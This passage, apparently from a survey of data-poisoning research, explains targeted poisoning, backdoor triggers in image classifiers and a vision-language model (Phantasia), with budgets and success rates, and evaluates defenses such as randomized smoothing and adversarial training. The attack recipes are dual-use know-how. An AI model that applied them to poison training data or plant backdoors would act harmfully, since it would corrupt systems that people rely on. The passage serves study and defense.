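In one of their examples, the target is an otter that the model should classify as a Labrador retriever, and the poisoned pictures are photographs of Labradors. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's chosen label. Let g_p be the sum of the gradients on the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data, keeps its parameters fixed, and solves:

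min over δ of 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for each poisoned picture

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it equals 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. In that case, when the victim's training algorithm follows g_p to fit the Labradors, it also makes the network more likely to call the otter a Labrador.

Feature collision depends on where a fixed set of layers places two images in feature space. Gradient matching instead works through the updates that training makes to the parameters of every layer, so retraining the early layers is part of how the attack succeeds and doesn't automatically undo it.

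Matching gradients doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds when the victim trains from scratch, because the attacker matches them at only one set of parameters, while the victim's network passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues proved that the training steps lower the target's loss on the wrong label if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. They checked the alignment experimentally and found that its average stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but became negative on clean data.

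In a direct comparison of objectives, ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and pixel changes limited to 16/255. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, feature collision 1.25%, and MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates several steps of the victim's training, 42.5%. Feature collision reached 52.5% on a shallower network with a looser bound, so it can work when the victim trains from scratch, but it seems to depend on the network being simple.

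On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training set (about 640 images), with perturbations bounded by 8/255, succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Computing the poison took less than four hours on a GPU, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker knew less about the victim's model. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with a bound of 8/255, poison designed on ResNet-18 worked in 45% of trials against ResNet-18 but only 8% against VGG11. Designing the poison on several networks together raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. In a test on Google's Cloud AutoML, with 0.1% of ImageNet poisoned and a much looser bound of 32/255, the attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs. It was the top answer in only one, so the test is limited evidence that the attack is practical against a commercial service.

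The later targeted attacks on CLIP models, by Carlini and Terzis in 2021 and *ToxicTextCLIP* in 2025, poisoned far smaller shares of the training data. But both attached false captions to the target picture itself, so they don't lower the 2020 figures for an attacker who has to keep every label correct.

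## Backdoors planted through training data

Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger, including photographs nobody has taken yet.

Let T be the trigger function, which takes an image x and returns the same image with the trigger, T(x). The attacker chooses a subset I of the N training images and replaces each chosen pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) with (T(xᵢ), yᵢ′). In a dirty-label attack, yᵢ′ is the attacker's target label t. In a clean-label attack, yᵢ′ is the original label yᵢ. The poison rate ρ (rho) is |I|/N. The victim then trains a model f on the result. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the attack success rate as a probability over unseen test images:

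attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

The attacker wants the success rate to be close to 1, with clean accuracy unchanged. The success rate should count only images whose true class isn't the target class t. Otherwise, with ten equally sized classes, a model that ignores the trigger would score about 10%.

### BadNets on handwritten digits

The smallest trigger in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is a single pixel. The dataset is MNIST, which has 60,000 small grayscale training images of handwritten digits. The bottom right corner of these images is always dark.

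1. The attacker picks some training images at random and copies them.
2. In each copy, the attacker brightens one pixel in the bottom right corner and changes the label to the next digit, so a 3 with the bright pixel gets the label "4".
3. The copies go into the training set with the originals, and an ordinary network trains on all of them.

The network made errors on 0.48% of clean test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.50% of a network trained without the copies. When the corner pixel was bright, it gave the attacker's label, which was the next digit, more than 99% of the time. To do this, it still had to recognize the original digit, so it had learned the backdoor as a second rule alongside the normal one. Some filters in the network's first layer, which detect small local patterns, responded specifically to the trigger. The attack still worked when backdoored copies made up 10% of the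 training images.

### Why a network learns the trigger

The bright pixel is the only feature of a mislabeled 3 that indicates the label "4", and it predicts the attacker's label every time. The pixel is a shortcut, like the perturbations in unlearnable examples.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, express this as a formula for dirty-label attacks. Let p(x) be how common images like x are among clean images, and q(x) how common they are among triggered ones. The best possible classifier for the poisoned data assigns the target label this probability:

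Pr(t | x) = [(1 − ρ) · p(x) · Pr_clean(t | x) + ρ · q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) · p(x) + ρ · q(x)]

Here Pr_clean(t | x) is the probability of label t under clean data. If no clean image looks like x, then p(x) = 0 and the formula gives exactly 1, however small the poison rate is. If clean data does contain images like x, the poisoned examples have to outnumber them. Suppose x is 1,000 times as common among triggered images as among clean ones, and is never labeled t in clean data. The target label then has a probability of about 91% with a poison rate of 1%, and about 50% with a rate of 0.1%.

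The formula assumes a perfect learner with unlimited data, so it can't be used to predict how many poisoned examples an attacker needs to backdoor a real network. It does explain why the attacker needs fewer of them when the trigger is strange.

### Poisoning the data or controlling the training

A data-only attacker submits images, sometimes with labels, and waits for someone else to train on them. An attacker who controls training, typically because they supply the model, can also choose the loss function, alter each batch or edit the finished weights. Researchers call both kinds of attack poisoning.

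The attacker in *BadNets* is the outsourced trainer, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size for training to work. But the attack doesn't strictly need control over training. Wang and colleagues later ran a patch attack of this kind by changing only the data, and it succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the images poisoned.

Another experiment in *BadNets* does need access to the weights, which an attacker who can only submit pictures doesn't have. The attacker backdoored a network for US traffic signs, and the victim retrained its last layers on clean Swedish ones. The trigger still lowered accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%. When the attacker also multiplied the weights leading into the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

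### Blended and warped images

A reviewer who looks through the training set may notice a white square. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, avoided the visible patch by blending a whole picture k faintly into each poisoned image:

T(x) = α · k + (1 − α) · x

The attacker tampers only with training data and knows neither the victim's network nor the rest of its training data. On a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images, 115 poisoned images (about 0.02% of the data) were enough for a success rate of 97.43% when k was random noise.

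However, the trigger was faint only during training, when the attacker used α = 0.2 in the poisoned images. At test time the attacker used α = 0.5. With a test-time α of 0.1, the same backdoor worked less than 2% of the time. Blending therefore hides the trigger better in the training set than in the attacker's test image.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as the trigger instead of adding a pattern to it. The attack gives each point on a coarse grid (4 by 4 in the main tests) a small random shift, interpolates smoothly between the points, and resamples the image along the resulting field. Every triggered image uses the same field, but the pixel values that change depend on the picture, so there is no fixed patch to find. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 94.15%. Forty people who had learned how the attack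 works misjudged 38.6% of the warped traffic signs as genuine, where guessing would give 50%. For four earlier kinds of trigger, they misjudged at most 8.7%.

WaNet requires full control of training. With ordinary poisoning it reached similar accuracy and attack success, but the network learned small pixel artifacts of the resampling instead of the warp, and a defense that reconstructs triggers detected the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran fixed this with a "noise mode", which applies other random warps to a further share of the training images and keeps their correct labels, so that only the chosen warp predicts the target. A data-only attacker could perhaps imitate this by submitting such images, but at the reported settings they would have to control 30% of the training data, with the chosen warp applied to 10% and other warps to 20%.

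Abbasi and colleagues nevertheless list WaNet under dataset poisoning. Another recent comparison, *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), marks it as clean-label, though WaNet changes the labels. Someone relying on either list could easily choose a defense that needs a training set they will never receive.

### Triggers that differ between images or classes

A warping attack applies the same warp field to every image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), each poisoned image gets its own noise pattern, so a defender who compares poisoned images finds no common pattern. The attacker trains an encoder to hide a short text in an image and a decoder to recover it. The encoder then hides the same text, such as the name of the target class, in every poisoned image, but the noise that carries the text depends on the image.

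This attack is data-only and needs no knowledge of the victim's network. It succeeded 99.5% of the time on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned, and more than 95% of the time with 2%. An encoder trained on photographs of faces worked almost as well on ImageNet, so the attacker can train the encoder without the victim's data. The largest change the noise made to any value averaged about 83 steps out of 255, roughly ten times the usual bound of 8 for perturbed inputs.

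Li and colleagues also tested whether the triggers are specific to each image by adding the noise made for one image to another. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell to 23.3%. On a face dataset it stayed at 98.1%, possibly because aligned faces are so similar that the noise made for them is too. The triggers are therefore probably less image-specific in face recognition, which would give a defender more of a common pattern to look for.

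Source-specific triggers work only on images from one or a few classes. A defender who tests a suspected trigger on images from many classes would see most of them keep their correct labels. The attacker can train this behavior by adding the trigger to source-class images given the target label, and to images of other classes that keep their correct labels. The attacker needs only to supply images and control their labels, but the second group increases the number of images required.

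The traffic-sign attack in *BadNets* comes close to this. It relabeled only stop signs, and adding a yellow square made the network classify 90.3% of them as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues measured the square's effect only on stop signs in that experiment, so the result doesn't show whether it also affected other signs. *Narcissus* describes two earlier clean-label attacks, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent, that work on one source class at a time because they design the poison around a pair of classes. It treats this as a weakness because the attacker can't use the trigger on images from every class, but the restriction may also make the backdoor harder to find.

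### Backdoors with correct labels

The basic clean-label attack stamps an arbitrary trigger on images of the target class, but the model can learn to classify those images by the object instead of the trigger. In the *Narcissus* experiments, this attack had to poison about 70% of the target-class images in CIFAR-10. The Label-Consistent attack, an improvement that predates *Narcissus*, first perturbs the images to make the object harder to recognize, so that the trigger is easier to learn. But the attacker needs images from every class to make the perturbations.

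*Narcissus* instead uses a better trigger, a faint pattern that the attacker optimizes on a surrogate network to push images toward the interior of the target class. A network then responds to the pattern as it would to an especially typical feature of that class. The attack is data-only and requires representative images of the target class and some public pictures from the same general task, such as other people's faces for a face-recognition system. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's other classes.

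On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 training images each, poisoning 0.05% of the data (50 images, or a tenth of the target class) gave a success rate of 85.81%. Existing clean-label attacks reached 1.72% with the same number of poisoned images, even though they had access to all the training data.

A trigger that resembles the target class might also fool a model trained without the poison. Part of the attack's success would then come from the trigger acting as an ordinary input perturbation rather than from the poisoning. The attack success rate is therefore most informative when reported with the same trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model.

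### Objects as triggers

Digital triggers are of little use if the attacker can't tamper with the camera. Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test covered only one sign, but it shows that a backdoor trained on digitally pasted squares can respond to a paper one.

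Chen and colleagues tested physical triggers more thoroughly, in a data-only attack. Five people put on the same sunglasses, then the same reading glasses, and posed at five angles for each. For each person tested, the poison contained the 20 photographs of the other four people, plus ordinary face pictures with the glasses faintly blended in. With the sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the attack worked on every photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. The attack worked less well with the reading glasses, perhaps because they cover less of the face.

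The attacker edits nothing digitally at test time, but the training set still needed edited pictures because real photographs alone didn't work well enough. Abbasi and colleagues summarize later experiments with sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts as showing that such triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. That sensitivity is a bigger problem for an attacker who wants a passing car to misread a sign, and may get only one attempt, than for one who can try several angles at a face-recognition lock.

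### Budgets and success rates in recent attacks

Attack papers often test under different conditions, which makes their budgets hard to compare. Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks with the same poison rates and the same training procedure. These are their success rates on CIFAR-10 with no defense in place:

| Attack | Trigger | 0.5% (250 images) | 1% (500 images) | 5% (2,500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
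| BadNets | Patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | Faint overlay | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Sample-specific | Hidden text | 48.3% | 84.1% | 98.1% |
| BppAttack | Coarser color values | 5.1% | 12.8% | 98.3% |
| Adaptive-Blend | Overlay built to defeat clustering | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| WaveAttack | Fine detail added to the image | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DSA | Optimized for each image | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

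The plain patch from 2017 works as well as any newer attack. The later attacks are better hidden, but some require poisoning more of the training data. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the sample-specific attack works less than half the time and BppAttack hardly ever works.

DSA, the density-aware attack, combines a small budget with triggers that differ between images. It is based on the formula for Pr(t | x), whose values are favorable to the attacker where triggered images are common and clean ones are rare. One network estimates the ratio between the two densities at each triggered image, and another generates triggers that push the images further into regions where clean images are rare. The networks alternate because changing the triggers also changes the ratio. The triggers change no pixel value by more than 4/255, so unlike a white square, they are well within the usual bound for perturbed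 inputs. The attack is data-only, but the attacker has to train their own clean classifier to design the triggers.

At a poison rate of 0.5%, DSA succeeded between 97.8% and 100% of the time on four datasets, so its lowest result is slightly below the "above 99%" in the paper's abstract. DSA is designed to survive repair, because retraining a poisoned model on clean pictures can't correct much in a region where there are almost no clean pictures. However, SampDetox, one defense in the same paper, cut DSA's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 17%.

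Feng and colleagues report that Eminence, a data-only attack first posted in December 2025, works with much less poisoned data. They optimize one faint overlay so that images from all classes end up close together in a surrogate network's latent space when it is added to them. This cluster tends to lie between the classes, where there are few clean images, so a few poisoned examples can make the model assign the target label to the whole region. With 0.01% of the data poisoned (five images on CIFAR-10), success rates ranged from 94% to 100% on convolutional networks and from 87% to 100% on transformers.

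There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, but its own table shows drops of up to 7.6 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet. Ten images out of 100,000 seem unlikely to do that much damage, so differences between training runs may account for some of it. The measurement problem with *Narcissus* is also more serious here. If a trigger gathers all images in one place, an unpoisoned network may well give them all the same label, in which case five poisoned images would have added little to the attack's success.

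The comparison with older attacks also looks too favorable to the new attack. Feng and colleagues report that BadNets needs a 7% poisoning budget to pass 90% success, whereas Wang and colleagues got 100% at 0.5% on the same dataset. Different training settings can change these thresholds, but a gap of at least fourteenfold suggests that defenders shouldn't rely on a paper promoting a new attack for an older attack's budget.

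### Backdoors in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer in free text, so a backdoor can do more than switch a label. Most earlier attacks make the model insert a fixed sentence whenever it sees the trigger, so they are easy to catch. The paper that introduced *Phantasia* adapted a text filter that deletes words that don't fit the rest of the answer. The filter cut the success rates of two such attacks, TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%.

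*Phantasia* makes the model answer a hidden question instead of the user's when a picture contains a trigger. If the hidden question is "What colors are most prominent in this image?", the model describes the picture's colors even when the user asks about something else. The reply depends on what the picture shows, so no fixed phrase reveals the attack. In a robot or a car, the model could identify the second-closest object when the system had asked for the closest. The trigger is faint random noise that resembles the grain of a poor photograph.

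The attacker supplies the model and fully controls its training. They first fine-tune a "teacher" copy to answer the hidden question when asked it openly. They then train a "student" copy, which the victim will download, to give the same answers when a picture contains the trigger and the user asks something else. They also train the student to attend to the same parts of the picture as the teacher and to assign similar probabilities to each word.

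On the BLIP model, the attack's measured success was 55% and 73% on two question-answering datasets, but only 13% and 20% on two captioning datasets. The captioning figures probably understate the attack, because the hidden task was to write an advertising slogan for the scene and the score measured how closely the output matched one reference slogan. By a separate measure, every triggered output followed the attacker's instruction.

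The text filter removed nothing from *Phantasia*'s answers. Another defense overlays other pictures on the input and checks whether the output varies as much as it should. It detected the attack when the hidden question called for the wrong kind of answer, such as two words where the user expected a full caption, but failed when the hidden question suited the task.

Poisoned data alone may be able to plant much of the behavior, without the elaborate training. A simpler BadNets-style version, which only fine-tunes the model on clean and poisoned examples, scored within about two and a half percentage points of *Phantasia* on both question-answering datasets. But half of the examples in *Phantasia*'s own fine-tuning set are poisoned, and someone posting pictures on the web is very unlikely to reach that share.

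## Defenses built for perturbed inputs, tested on poisoned training data

Researchers designed adversarial training and randomized smoothing to keep a classifier's prediction the same when an attacker slightly alters an image at test time. Clean-label poison also consists largely of slight changes to images, so training a classifier to be insensitive to such changes might protect it from the poison too. This worked in some experiments, but in others the same training made the attack easier.

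### How the two defenses work

Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss near each training image, instead of the loss on the image itself:

min over θ of the average of max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), over all δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

At each step, adversarial training takes a batch of images, uses projected gradient descent to find a perturbation of each image that raises the loss, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It repeats the search for every batch because the worst perturbation changes as the network changes. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

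Randomized smoothing changes how a trained network answers. A program makes many copies of the input image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, has the network label them all, and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below r can change the answer, where

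r = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under it to the left. The length r is called the certified radius, and the guarantee is called a certificate. The program can only estimate pA and pB from samples, so it uses a cautious lower bound for pA and upper bound for pB, and gives no answer when the vote is too close.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and all the remaining copies get the runner-up label, so that pB = 1 − pA. If pA = 0.99, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, and r is about 0.58. If pA falls to 0.90, they are 1.28 and −1.28, and r is about 0.32. The same label still wins by a wide margin, but r has shrunk by nearly half. A poisoner can therefore weaken the guarantee without changing any predictions.

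Smoothing also depends on how the network was trained, because ordinary networks perform poorly on noisy images. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) reports an average certified radius close to zero for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10's "ship" class, and about 0.5 for the same network trained on noisy images. The paper studies three methods of training networks for smoothing. Gaussian augmentation adds noise to the training images, SmoothAdv trains adversarially against the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a term to the loss that directly rewards a larger radius.

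### Poison made for the wrong training method

Mehra and colleagues assumed an attacker who can perturb every training image of one class without changing any labels. On CIFAR-10 they perturbed the ship images, a tenth of the training set, by at most 0.03 in the L-infinity norm, slightly less than 8/255. On MNIST they perturbed the images of the digit 8 by at most 0.1. They trained the victim model from scratch and averaged the results over five random starting points.

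The first poison was designed to defeat ordinary training, and it cut that method's accuracy on clean ships from 92.7% to 0.4%. With Gaussian augmentation, the same poison lowered accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.4%. With SmoothAdv, accuracy fell by about 4.5 percentage points, and with MACER it rose slightly, by less than the variation between runs.

The defense works against this attacker, who had prepared for a different training method. The result doesn't show what happens when the attacker expects the noise.

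### Poison made for the certificate

For the second attack, Mehra and colleagues used the robust training method as the inner level of the two-level formula. At the outer level, the attacker chose perturbations to minimize the average certified radius on the target class. A radius based on counted votes has no useful gradient, so they averaged the network's probabilities over the noisy copies instead. They also restarted the simulated network occasionally so that the poison would not depend on one training run.

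These results are for ships. An image counts as certified correct if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly with a radius above zero.

| Training method | σ | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified correct, clean data | Certified correct, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.25 | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.221 | 75.0% | 42.3% |
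| MACER | 0.25 | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| MACER | 0.5 | 0.759 | 0.521 | 72.9% | 65.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.277 | 65.8% | 49.1% |

The paper summarizes the damage as a cut of more than 30% in the average radius. Every row here shows a cut of that size, the largest being 89%. On MNIST the cuts ranged from 25% to 64%, and four of the nine were below 30%.

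The poison's design matters as well as its size. Blending a faint watermark into the ships instead, within the same limit, reduced the radius in the first row only to 0.470. The optimized poison also worked on deeper networks and on training methods the attacker had not prepared for. Poison made against Gaussian augmentation, the simplest of the three methods, was very effective against the other two.

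A one-dimensional example shows how correctly labeled images can do this. Suppose each image is a single number and the classifier puts its threshold halfway between the averages of two classes of equal size. The attacker shifts every training ship by ε, away from the other class. The threshold moves ε/2 in the same direction, which brings it ε/2 closer to the unaltered test ships. Something similar seems to happen in real networks. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation and σ = 0.25, the average L2 change needed to fool the smoothed classifier on a ship fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

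In the one-dimensional example, only the average shift matters, so an attacker who controls half of the class has to move each image twice as far. Few attackers could alter all the ships in a dataset collected from many websites. The experiment therefore fits a malicious data supplier better than an attacker who buys a few expired domains.

### What a certificate still guarantees

The formula for r holds whatever parameters training produces, so the smoothed answer for a given image stays constant within r of that image. The attack leaves every certificate true but gives the victim a worse network, whose certificates cover less.

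A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays constant, not that it is right. In the first row of the table, 73% of ships got a wrong label or no answer after poisoning. If a poisoned network labels 95% of a ship's noisy copies "airplane" and the rest "ship", then with σ = 0.25 the formula certifies "airplane" within a radius of about 0.41. Mehra and colleagues counted such a radius as zero because they knew the true label. A system in use has no true label to check against, so it would report a fairly strong guarantee for a wrong answer.

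A clean test set would reveal damage this severe. But a backdoor might leave the radii on ordinary images intact, because its trigger can change an image by much more than the radius. The white square described earlier has an L2 size of about 4.2, roughly seven times the radius of 0.58. A guarantee against poisoning would have to cover changes to the training set, which smoothing over training sets tries to do.

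### Adversarial training against availability attacks

Adversarial training has a much better record against availability attacks, and there is a simple argument for why it should. Suppose the attacker has moved each training image by at most ε and kept its label. The original image then lies within ε of the poisoned one. Adversarial training with the same ε looks for the worst image within that distance, so the loss it finds is at least as high as the loss on the original. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove this for any classifier and any data distribution:

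average loss on clean data ≤ average worst-case loss on poisoned data

Reducing the right-hand side lowers an upper bound on the left-hand side. For this to help the defender, the labels must be correct, the defender's perturbation limit must be at least as large as the attacker's in the same norm, and the network must reach a low worst-case loss that generalizes to new images.

They tested six ways of perturbing all of CIFAR-10 within 8/255, close relatives of the unlearnable examples described earlier. These are a ResNet-18's accuracies on clean test images:

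| Perturbation of the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Produced by a specially trained network | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
| Each image pushed toward a wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image pushed toward its own class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, toward a wrong class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
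| One pattern per class, toward its own class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Adversarial training recovers nearly all of the accuracy it can, since it reaches only 85.2% even on clean data. That is nine points below standard training, and the defender loses those points whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. Random noise of the same maximum size lowers clean accuracy very little but hardly helps against poisoning, because it rarely cancels the attacker's pattern.

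The defender may not need to know the attacker's exact limit. In a separate test where the attacker's L2 limit was 0.5, the defender's best limit was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. The proof doesn't cover these smaller limits, so they worked because the actual attacks were weaker than the worst case.

### Poison aimed at adversarial training

Besides redesigning unlearnable examples to survive adversarial training, an attacker can leave clean accuracy alone and target robustness, which is usually the reason for using adversarial training. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, perturbed every training image toward its own class by up to 8/255. They computed the perturbations on a slightly robust network because perturbations from an ordinary network did less harm.

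Adversarially training a ResNet-18 on these images, also with a bound of 8/255, raised its accuracy on clean test images from 82.2% to 88.1% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks on inputs, from 47.0% to 35.4%. An engineer who checked only clean accuracy would therefore see an improvement. Four earlier availability attacks had left accuracy under AutoAttack between 44.8% and 47.3%.

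A simple statistical model of the data offers an explanation. In this model, images contain a few strong features and many faint ones, each weakly correlated with the class. Adversarial training normally makes the network ignore the faint features, because a perturbation of size ε can reverse them. The poison strengthens each faint feature by ε, so a perturbation of that size only cancels the increase, and the network keeps using these features. At test time they are back to their natural strength, and the attacker can reverse them.

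The remedy is to train with a larger bound. A bound of 2ε is always enough in principle, because the original image lies within ε of the poisoned one and the attacker at test time can move it by another ε. In the experiment, a bound of 14/255 restored accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.6% and lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%. Finding that value required a separate round of adversarial training for each bound tried.

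This attack also works only if most of the dataset is poisoned. When 80% of the images were clean, accuracy under a somewhat weaker test attack was 50.6%, the same as with no poison.

### Opposite results on backdoors

*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) reported that adversarial training makes networks easier to backdoor. But *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) used adversarial training to stop a backdoor almost completely. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found both effects, depending on the trigger and the kind of perturbation. The table gives attack success rates for adversarial training with an L-infinity bound.

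| Experiment | Trigger | Labels of poisoned images | Training bound | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Faint X in a corner | False | 0.3 | 100% | 0–5% |
| Weng and colleagues, MNIST | 3 by 3 patch | Correct | 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 by 3 patch | Correct | 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Weng and colleagues, ImageNet | 21 by 21 patch | Correct | 8/255 | 3.9% | 65.4% |
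| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Faint overlay on the whole image | False | 4/255 | 98.5% | 4.6% |

Manoj and Blum limited their trigger to a change of 0.3, the same as the training bound. Suppose the training data contains a clean 3 and a copy of it with the faint X and the false label "0". Adversarial training on the clean picture pushes the network to answer "3" for everything within 0.3 of it, including the copy, while training on the copy pushes it to answer "0". The network can't fit both, and most of the pictures are clean, so it fits those and gets the poisoned ones wrong. Its training errors fit this explanation closely. With 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the data poisoned, it got 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% of the training images wrong.

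Those errors are also a sign of tampering. Manoj and Blum prove that if a defender knows which triggers are possible, has enough data and can fully minimize the worst-case loss, the final loss will either be low, meaning the model resists the backdoor, or high, revealing the tampering. Real defenders meet these conditions only roughly. The experiment used a small network trained for only two passes over the data.

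In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, the poisoned pictures had correct labels, so they didn't contradict the clean ones. A patch also changes its few pixels by far more than 8/255, so the perturbations used in training can't erase it. But they can blur the faint details that an ordinary network uses to recognize the object, which leaves the patch as one of the most dependable signs of the class. The researchers give essentially this explanation, based on maps of the pixels that most affect each network's answer.

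*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* claims a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. The paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-review suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones and so tend to pick up triggers that always appear with the correct class. The narrower claim fits the later evidence better, but neither easily explains one of the paper's own results. Adversarial training raised one trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%, even though the trigger only removed the blue from a small region, a change people barely notice.

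The effect was large even for very small attacks. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, attack success rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger and the usual poison rate of 5%, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. For ImageNet, 5% is far above the clean-label ceiling, so it can't be a share of the whole dataset, and the ImageNet row isn't directly comparable with the others.

Interval bound propagation, a certified defense, did no better. It trains a network to have provable limits, or certificates, on how far a perturbation can move its outputs. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 81.8% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%, even though the certificates remained valid.

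### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Gao and colleagues varied the bound as well as the kind of perturbation used in adversarial training. As the bound increased, L-infinity training first made a clean-label patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 more successful, as Weng and colleagues had found. At a bound of 12/255, the backdoor worked every time. At 16/255, its success rate dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

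Spatial adversarial training, which shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their values, stopped patches with a much smaller loss of accuracy. It reduced a checkerboard patch's success rate from 100% to 3%, with a clean accuracy of 84%. Random shifts that lowered accuracy by the same amount left the patch's success rate at 45%. The researchers suggest that moving the pixels easily distorts a small pattern. A large overlay survives such shifts, and its success rate stayed at about 80% after spatial training. L-infinity training with a small bound nearly eliminated the overlay's success. Every kind of adversarial training they tried worked against WaNet's warps.

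A defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined L-infinity and spatial perturbations. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no attack exceeded 5.5%. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the defense lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, and one overlay attack still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

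These are some of the best results for adversarial training against backdoors, but they come from attacks that didn't anticipate it. The researchers did try an adaptive attack, which used gradient matching to design poison against an adversarially trained network. It succeeded less than 3% of the time, but it reached at most 48.7% even against ordinary training, so it was weak to begin with. They also tested it only against L-infinity training, not the combined defense. Mehra and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since noise training also looked safe until someone optimized the poison against it.

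### Adversarial training alongside other defenses

Adversarial training can also help or hinder a second defense. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that filter out poisoned images before training. With ordinary training and false labels, the filters detected 82% and 100% of the poisoned images at a poison rate of 5% on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training and correct labels, they detected 50% and 48% at the same poison rate, about 10% at a rate of 1%, and about 5% at a rate of 0.5%. The detection rates under adversarial training nearly equal the poisoned share of the target class, so the filters seem to have done no better than picking images from that class at random. The comparison changed the labels as well as the training, so adversarial training may not fully explain the drop.

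Adversarial training instead helped a defense that reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the network to ignore it. The defense cut the patch's success rate on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 99.9% to zero. For a more complex watermark, it left a success rate of 39.3% when the network had ordinary training with false labels, but only 1.2% when it had adversarial training with correct labels.

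Perturbed images can also help repair a network that already has a backdoor. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) perturbed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to cause misclassification without targeting a particular class. A clean network's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes, but a backdoored network mostly gave the attacker's target label. The perturbed images also had latent representations similar to those of images with the trigger. Further training on the perturbed images with their correct labels therefore works much like training on correctly labeled triggered images, which weakens the link between trigger and target. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, because perturbations found this way tend to resemble it.

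## Finding poisoned images before or during training

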